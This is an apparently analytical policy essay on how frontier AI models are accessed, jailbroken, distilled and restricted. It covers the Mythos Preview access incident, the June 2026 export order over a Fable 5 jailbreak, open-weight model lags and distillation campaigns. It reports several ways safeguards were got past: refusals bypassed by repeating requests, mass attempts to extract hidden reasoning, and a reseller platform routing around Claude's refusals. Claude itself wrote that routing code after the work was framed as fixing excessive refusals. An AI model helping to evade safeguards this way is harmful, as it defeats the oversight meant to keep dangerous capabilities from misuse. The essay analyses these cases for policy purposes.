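In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. Anthropic had offered it only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, to help them strengthen their defences. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April, citing a person familiar with the matter and documents Bloomberg had seen, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

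According to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's reporting, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, partly from information that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. It reportedly had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, and it still had access when the story came out. Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that its own systems had been compromised.

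This was unauthorised access, and none of these reports describes a theft of weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off.

The incident still counts as capture, and better protection of weights would not necessarily have prevented it. RAND's scale measures resistance to the theft of weights, while other safeguards have to address the misuse of legitimate connections. A developer could therefore secure its weights very well and still let the wrong people use the model through a supplier. A state could look for the same kind of opening, with better means of finding one.

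### The cost to research and the case for government help

Security at the higher levels slows research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code would need to be tested and signed first. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them, which Thiergart and colleagues admit could make such training infeasible. Protecting research methods would affect even more of researchers' daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels to restrict where researchers can travel and whom they can talk to.

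A company that accepted all this alone would risk falling behind its competitors. The task force proposes building the facilities now and imposing the restrictions only when a model becomes dangerous enough to need them. That spares researchers for a while, but the company has to recognise six months in advance when the restrictions will be needed. It also has to keep existing intruders out of the new network, and the most skilled of them may have been in its systems for years.

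Companies also need government help with some of this work. They lack the government's classified intelligence on foreign hackers and its powers to investigate job applicants, and some manufacturing programmes for trusted chips are open only to government contractors. Gekker and colleagues, who drew on more than 20 experts, therefore recommend partnerships in which the government shares intelligence and helps pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and would profit from some of the recommendations, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

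The case for government help is strong, especially on vetting. But RAND's list of organisations that have had severe breaches includes several American intelligence agencies, so government methods don't guarantee security. Cooperation also depends on politics. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, put its nuclear work with the NNSA in doubt.

### Whether any system can stop a leading state

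RAND's experts disagreed on whether the top of the scale is achievable. Their views ranged from thinking that SL3 measures were enough against every attacker to claiming that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. Public evidence cannot settle this because such operations are rare and mostly stay secret. The pessimists have the stronger argument for models on public sale, since RAND considered it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. The question remains open for a fully isolated model because no AI company has yet built the kind of system that the task force describes.

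Imperfect security would still be worth having. A developer at SL4 would force a leading state to use one of its few top-priority operations on the theft, and could probably keep out many weaker states. Against the leading states, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy of deterrence first. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on deterrence where they think security will fail. But the United States can only punish a theft that it has discovered and traced to a particular country, and it may do neither if the thief copies the weights without being noticed.

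## The US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Strong security can keep a state from copying a model's weights, but it doesn't stop foreign customers from using the model over the internet. In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict such use by requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It dropped the requirement 18 days later. The reported worry was mainly that the models could help people break into computer systems, not build nuclear weapons. But the government could claim the same power over a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as skill at missile guidance.

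### From release to recall and back

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on sale to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order sets up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models |
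| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and it took effect immediately, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it did not exempt citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time,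 so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available, so the order would not have stopped anyone using Claude Opus 4.8 to write missile software.

Mythos 5, the less protected model, became available again first, though only to some users. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the second letter, which exempted certain partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but kept the requirement for Fable 5. The government was evidently more willing to trust a short list of known organisations with a dangerous model than to rely on a filter to make a model safe for the general public. On the same day, another developer released new models only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, which had requested this but not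 ordered it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which withdrew the requirement for all exports, including access by foreigners inside the United States. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce."

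### The jailbreak that prompted the order

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Accounts differ on how serious the bypass was. Mayer Brown, relying on press coverage, says senior officials were warned that it gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding previously unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied on 12 June that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known flaws. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

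Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. But every other model the company tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also find the same flaws. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company.

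These tests are good evidence about the flaws described in the Amazon report but weaker evidence about the bypass, because a hostile user might have taken the technique further than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and it had a strong interest in getting its product back on the market. The government's change of mind doesn't show how dangerous the bypass was, since officials might have decided either that the danger was small or that Anthropic had fixed the problem.

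### What changed in the safeguards

Fable 5's classifiers stop the model from answering cybersecurity requests they detect as potentially harmful. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin affects how much a jailbreak matters. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak enables one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak enables a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards alongside Anthropic's own teams, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expects someone to find one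 eventually.

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks unreported techniques, which are the ones a capable intelligence service would use. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. So either the new classifier made almost no difference to what an attacker could learn about those flaws, in which case 18 days of disruption added very little security, or the bypass was more worrying than Anthropic's tests suggested.

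The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that its researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong." CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model. This makes the finding more credible, if Anthropic has reported it fairly. It also raises the question of why Commerce did not consult CAISI before acting or, if it did, why it overruled CAISI's researchers.

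Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks. These promises may be more useful than the classifier because they apply to future models.

### How the law treats a foreign user as an export

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for something it could previously do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. A letter binds the company on the day it arrives, whereas a public regulation usually takes months to write. Just Security considered this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

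American export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Under this rule, an export order could bar some of Anthropic's employees from using a model they worked on. Permanent residents of the United States normally do not count as foreign.

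Mayer Brown reports that the letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground concerns nuclear weapons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking skills gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict people from all countries.

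The government also had to treat the model as "technology," which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The letter did not identify that item. The regulations list "models" as a form of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it cannot have been written with AI in mind.

A harder question is whether using a model remotely is an export at all. A customer sends text to Anthropic's computers and receives text back, but the model stays on those computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that remote use of software is not an export if they transfer no technology or source code. Software companies have relied on those opinions since. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, and that the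 act would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators often propose bills to confirm a power that someone disputes.

The government's reading makes sense as policy, because someone who wants guidance software for a missile can use the model's answers without having the model file. But the same reasoning could cover any online engineering tool used by a foreigner, which is far more than Congress clearly authorised. Commerce avoided this problem in its November rule on chips by attaching conditions to the export of the hardware.

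Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it went beyond the government's powers. Because the order was withdrawn, the court may have nothing left to decide. If so, the next company to receive such an order will face the same uncertainty about whether the government has the power to issue it.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

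The Biden administration had taken a more conventional approach 17 months earlier, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It set a published threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training and exempted weights that anyone could download, so a company could work out in advance whether the rule applied to it.

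In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which Commerce said "would have stifled American innovation." Just Security finds the contrast with the June order remarkable, because the government had rejected licences for the weights of the largest models but now required licences for every foreign user of two models.

The two controls address different ways a model could be captured. A rule on weights governs companies that move their own models, for example to a data centre abroad where a local government might seize a copy. It lets prosecutors bring another charge against a thief but does not make the theft harder. The June order applied to customers and did not change where the weights were held. Neither control would have affected a state that had already stolen a model.

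### The encryption precedent

In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, the technology policy analyst Justin Sherman (2026) argues that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Encryption, which scrambles messages so only the intended reader can understand them, is the obvious test case.

Until 1996, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

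American companies sold versions with weaker encryption abroad, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers of the time to try them all. In 1995 a researcher in France broke one in eight days using idle computers. By the time the government lifted most of the controls in 2000, foreign companies were selling strong encryption too.

The controls left many ordinary users outside the United States with weak encryption for years, but anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it. A safeguard against weapons programmes has to stop determined users, even if it lets ordinary ones through.

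The comparison with encryption controls fits some kinds of AI better than others. Published or stolen weights are like PGP, which ran on the user's own computer and could not be taken back by its author. Anthropic was able to shut off Fable 5 worldwide within hours because the model ran on computers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. Encryption controls were never that effective. However, they also failed because people in other countries could write equally good software, and controls on AI face a similar problem. Once Kimi K2.7 could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, an American order could no longer keep that ability from foreigners. Access controls are most useful while an American company is clearly ahead, and that lead may last only months.

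### Nationality checks and trusted partners

Anthropic could not have complied through passport checks alone, because many people reach a model through their employer's software, which sends requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company might have to control every internal tool, automated agent and contractor that could pass a request to a restricted model. Anthropic often sees only the company's account, so it would depend on thousands of customers to check their own staff.

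This problem is worse at the scale of Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of users by Anthropic's count. If 100 million of them were foreign nationals and a check correctly turned away 99.9%, about 100,000 would still get through, and each could be a breach of the order. Most of those breaches would not matter for security, because the users would be students and office workers. The serious case would be a weapons programme that rented an American's verified account, and the check would record that user as an American.

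Nationality is also a crude measure of danger. A rule based on it excludes a Canadian hospital's security team but admits an American who works for a foreign arms dealer. Commerce seems to have recognised this by 26 June, when it exempted the foreign employees of trusted partners and relied on the organisations instead.

Trusted access works best for a capability that few people need. A government could vet the companies that defend power grids, or aerospace companies with a good reason to ask about missile guidance, but not everyone who writes software. Even a short list's security depends on the contractors of the organisations on it, as Anthropic learned in April when outsiders reached the earlier Mythos Preview through a supplier.

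### The case for speed and the case for a legal process

Commerce did not publish its reasons when it issued the order, but the argument for acting quickly is easy to infer. Officials had heard that people could get past the safeguards on a model that Anthropic itself described as better at hacking than all but the best human experts. Anyone could open an account. If the bypass was as serious as it sounded, a foreign intelligence service could use it over the weekend to break into systems, and nobody could undo that afterwards. Officials could suspend access immediately and lift the suspension later, which they did.

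This can be put as a simple test. If *p* is the chance that the bypass is truly dangerous, *L* the harm it would do while officials investigated, and *C* the cost of suspending the model, then suspension is worthwhile when

*pL* > *C*.

If *L* is $20 billion and *C* is $400 million, both invented figures, a 2% chance of danger is enough to justify the order. Officials who had only just heard about the bypass could easily have put the chance that high.

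The test is hard to get right because it has to work more than once. Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and warned that recalling a model over one of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. Ten such findings a year, each followed by an 18-day suspension, would take a model offline for about half the year. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to defend computer systems, which does more harm as the danger from foreign hackers grows.

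Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The secrecy of the June order damaged confidence in it. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. A published explanation could have addressed that speculation. Just Security also thought Commerce might have no alternative to private letters unless the government would consider broader safety rules.

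A shared way of rating jailbreaks would help officials decide which ones justify an emergency order. Anthropic proposed one on 30 June, and in November the Frontier Model Forum released a first version for comment. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would score 0 for added capability, because other models could do the same. But the baseline rises as models improve, so a jailbreak that scores 0 in 2028 could be more dangerous than one that scores 3 today. Because the scale concerns cyberattacks, it also would not help officials judge a jailbreak that unlocked help with missile software.

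Anthropic has since drafted its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, only Commerce could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The June order would almost certainly have failed that test on the evidence Anthropic describes. On a plain reading, an order against a model that helped a foreign government design a nuclear weapon would also fail, because the bill does not include nuclear weapons among the sources of risk.

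### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy outline that circulated in November, proposes that the government set standards before a crisis. It lists no author or sponsor and cites no bill, so it has no identifiable status in Congress.

It starts with a public scale of hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work on the scale with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it. It is modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories and the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities.

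Those nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds and how far the harm would spread if it escaped. Officials can measure the first and calculate the second, and a vault's category stays the same until someone moves the plutonium. AI has no similar quantity, so the agencies would have to rely on tests of what a model can do. The results can change when a user finds a better way to prompt the model or connects it to new tools, so a hazard level for AI would need frequent revision.

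The framework would also station federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, as regulators already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether safeguards were adequate against misuse and theft. This might have prevented the worst of the June affair, because an examiner at Anthropic could have tried the Amazon technique on Fable 5 and on older models, and told Commerce within a day or two whether it revealed anything new.

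This has had limits in banking, where Federal Reserve examiners identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not force the bank to fix them in time. The framework does not specify whether an AI examiner could stop a release. Its clearest penalties apply to defence contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems.

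Bills before Congress are more explicit about that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious ones, all of which would create a regulator within Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, is still a discussion draft. In an outline of 30 November, described in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also endorsed giving the government power to block unsafe models.

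For now, the system is mostly voluntary and partly secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing new models in August but had not yet released it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may find some Republican support for regulation, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Even if Congress adopted the November framework that month and the six months ran from then, the first hazard levels would not appear until July.

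## Open-weight models and copying by distillation

The Commerce Department's June order cut foreign users off from Claude Fable 5. No order could cut them off from Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released a month later, because anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines without asking Moonshot or any government.

A downloaded model works without an internet connection, so its developer cannot notice that a month of ordinary-looking questions is all for a missile project. If testers discover a dangerous ability after release, the developer can take the file off its website, but people who already have copies can keep using them and pass them on. A licence that forbids weapons work may deter a company worried about legal action, but it is unlikely to deter a secret weapons programme.

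Refusal training does come with the weights, but users can often undo it easily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals without undoing the training, by repeating the request a few times.

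### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has an index that combines many test results into one score of general ability. Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The individual scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But Epoch's ranges run from about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two models could be equally capable.

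| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, some suited to beginners and others to experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

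AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its tests. Epoch's general estimate of the lag grew slightly over a similar period. Neither change is large enough to establish a trend. The lag seems longer for specialised skills, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a seven-month lag in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Kimi K3 then improved on GLM-5.2, but it performed well below the newest closed models in the joint tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that it reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

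None of these estimates covers missiles or nuclear weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other skills. But if the lag for weapons engineering is similar, a safeguard on a closed model delays misuse by four to ten months, until people can download a model with the same ability and no effective safeguard. That delay is useful to someone fixing software flaws, but it matters much less to a missile programme that takes ten years.

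### The drone guidance tests

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published the closest thing to a measurement for weapons in September 2026, when it reported tests of AI models writing drone software. Each model got a written brief, basic programming tools and a simulated quadcopter that had a camera and imperfect sensors and flew in simulated wind. The model wrote flight software, launched the drone, received the kind of data an engineer would get from a test flight, then edited the code and launched again, up to 12 launches per trial.

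In the main test, the drone started in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that the testers had marked in the first camera frame, and the software had to steer the drone into the vehicle. Anthropic ran five trials in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches per model. The harder settings added evasive driving, camouflage or decoys.

| Model | Weights | Parked, visible car | Car at road speed | All nine settings |
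|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Kimi K3 hit the parked car in 9 of 60 launches (15%). Its overall rate of 1.6% also comes to about 9 hits, so it hit almost nothing else. Sonnet 5 had about 4 hits in total. Launches within a trial share much of their code, so one good program can produce several hits. Kimi K3's lead over Sonnet 5 is therefore uncertain, but Opus 5, with about 108 hits, is clearly ahead of both.

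Kimi K3 did much better at dropping a simulated payload. Its typical drop landed within five metres of a stationary target in 83% of flights, compared with nearly all flights for Opus 5. With a slowly moving target, the figures were 53% for Kimi K3 and 76% for Opus 5. Kimi K3 could also fly a route by satellite navigation, but when testers jammed or faked the signal, it finished more than 100 metres from its destination.

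These numbers come from simulation, and nobody flew the software on a real drone, so they are limited evidence of how it would perform in practice. The simulated camera images are far simpler than real ones, which makes the task easier, but real drones can carry better cameras and separate tracking equipment, which would also make it easier. The tests also included no human engineers working without AI for comparison, so they rank the models but cannot measure uplift.

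Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum, because a determined user would add web research, human judgement and real test flights. This is plausible, since a human partner could fix many of the weaker models' mistakes, but the tests didn't include one, so they don't measure how much a partner would help.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It competes with Moonshot, accuses it of copying Claude, and ends the study by arguing for protecting democracies' advantage in chips. It would benefit if governments saw open-weight rivals as dangerous. The findings only partly support that view, because Anthropic's own model produced the best drone software and Kimi K3 mostly failed the main test.

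### How distillation works

Open-weight developers can narrow their lag by distillation, which requires only the stronger model's answers. The stronger model is called the teacher and the one learning from it the student. A typical project has five steps:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. The most valuable replies include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.
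3. It cleans the replies and throws out the bad ones.
4. It trains the student to give the same replies.
5. It may then have the teacher grade the student's own answers, and use the grades for more training.

In the fourth step, if *x*ᵢ is a prompt and *y*ᵢ the teacher's reply, training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to reduce

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of saved exchanges and *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's reply to that prompt. The less likely the student is to reply as the teacher did, the larger *L* becomes.

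The formula also shows why safeguards get lost in distillation. The student learns only from the saved replies, so it learns to refuse weapons requests only if the developer keeps refusals among them. A classifier that screens the teacher's conversations is a separate system, so the student doesn't inherit it.

Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. It gives no figures. If the finding is right, developers can't prevent this by blocking only dangerous questions.

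### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The figures in Anthropic's September threat report add up to about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
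|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals make DeepSeek's campaign look smaller than it was. Its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's average.

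Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek but received Claude's answers, and the companies saved exchanges for training. One request came from someone working with data from a Russian government agency linked to the Ministry of Defence. Another user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person. Both users were apparently unaware that they were getting help from Claude, which Anthropic withholds from their countries.

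American security agencies made wider accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had to collect the data and train on it very quickly. That is possible for the last stage of training, but the allegation needs more evidence than the agencies' assertion.

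At least one of the agencies' dates looks wrong. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until 29 September 2025. The accusation itself agrees with Anthropic's records, but the error is a reason to treat the details with caution.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor results in hacking tests support the allegation of copying. A copied model might well be weak in a field where the teacher model often refuses to answer. But an independently trained model could have the same weakness, so this is only a hypothesis.

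Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people also accuse the American companies of training on others' data without permission. This weakens the companies' moral complaint, but it does not affect whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

### Defences against distillation

To stop distillation, a developer has to find the copiers among its paying customers. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which is easy to notice. With ten times as many accounts, the average would have been about 86 a day, fewer than many programmers send.

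Anthropic therefore looks for signs that many accounts belong to one network, and tries to identify the organisation behind it before banning all the accounts together. It also runs classifiers that detect extraction attempts, and makes users it finds suspicious prove their identity. Even so, when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

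Another defence is to make the answers less useful for copying. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Copiers responded by trying to make it reveal the full text. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Blocking 99.9% of those techniques would still have left the laboratory with at least 12.

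The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected copiers, which would spoil their training data without alerting them. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would also unknowingly get worse answers, which could be dangerous if they were designing a bridge or checking a drug dose. The agencies also recommend comparing records across AI companies, cloud providers and resellers, which is less likely to harm honest users. None of these measures can take back replies that a copier has already saved.

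### The reseller platform and substitution

Determined users often respond to strong safeguards by switching to a different model. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

In the clearest case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutes in countries where Claude is unavailable. The platform disguised its users' location and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

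Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and warned other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. It then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and added a test to check that requests Claude would refuse never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

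The classifier blocked every exchange about the grant application, but the virologists could still get an answer elsewhere, and Claude later helped edit papers from the same research. The Chinese researcher who built software for suppressing air defences also had an alternative, because the software was connected to a self-hosted model that no company could switch off.

Substitution limits what any single safeguard can achieve. If *a* is the help a guarded model could have given and *b* is the help available from the best model that doesn't refuse, the safeguard denies the user

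max(0, *a* − *b*).

The drone tests show that how much a safeguard on one model helps depends on the task. If Anthropic's classifiers stopped every request to Opus 5 for guidance software, a user who switched to Kimi K3 would see their success rate fall from 80% to 15% against the parked car, but only from nearly 100% to 83% when dropping a payload on a stationary target.

This gives each company an excuse to do nothing. If two equally capable models both lack safeguards, either developer can truthfully say that adding them would make no difference, because users would switch to the other model. If both developers add safeguards, users lose the help altogether. Companies therefore have good reason to coordinate, but a developer that publishes weights can undo the work of all the others.

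Safeguards still help even when users can switch to other models. When Anthropic's classifiers confined the bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models, the help was noticeably worse. Using several models also takes effort, and each extra account gives someone another chance to notice. A safeguard that pushes users onto a model six months behind is useful, provided that someone makes use of the delay.

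### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights see the developer's loss of control as an advantage. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. A company can adapt the model to a specialised task and rely on it for years, because no supplier can change or withdraw it. AISI accepts these benefits and adds that some safety research requires access to weights. Open models can also be cheaper to run. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

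For countries other than the United States and China, independence may be the strongest argument for open-weight models. The June export order cut off Fable 5 customers even in allied countries. A Brazilian bank or an Indian university that ran an open-weight model kept working that weekend. Governments that saw this have good reason to want models that Washington can't switch off, and they probably won't give them up just because an American company says they are dangerous.

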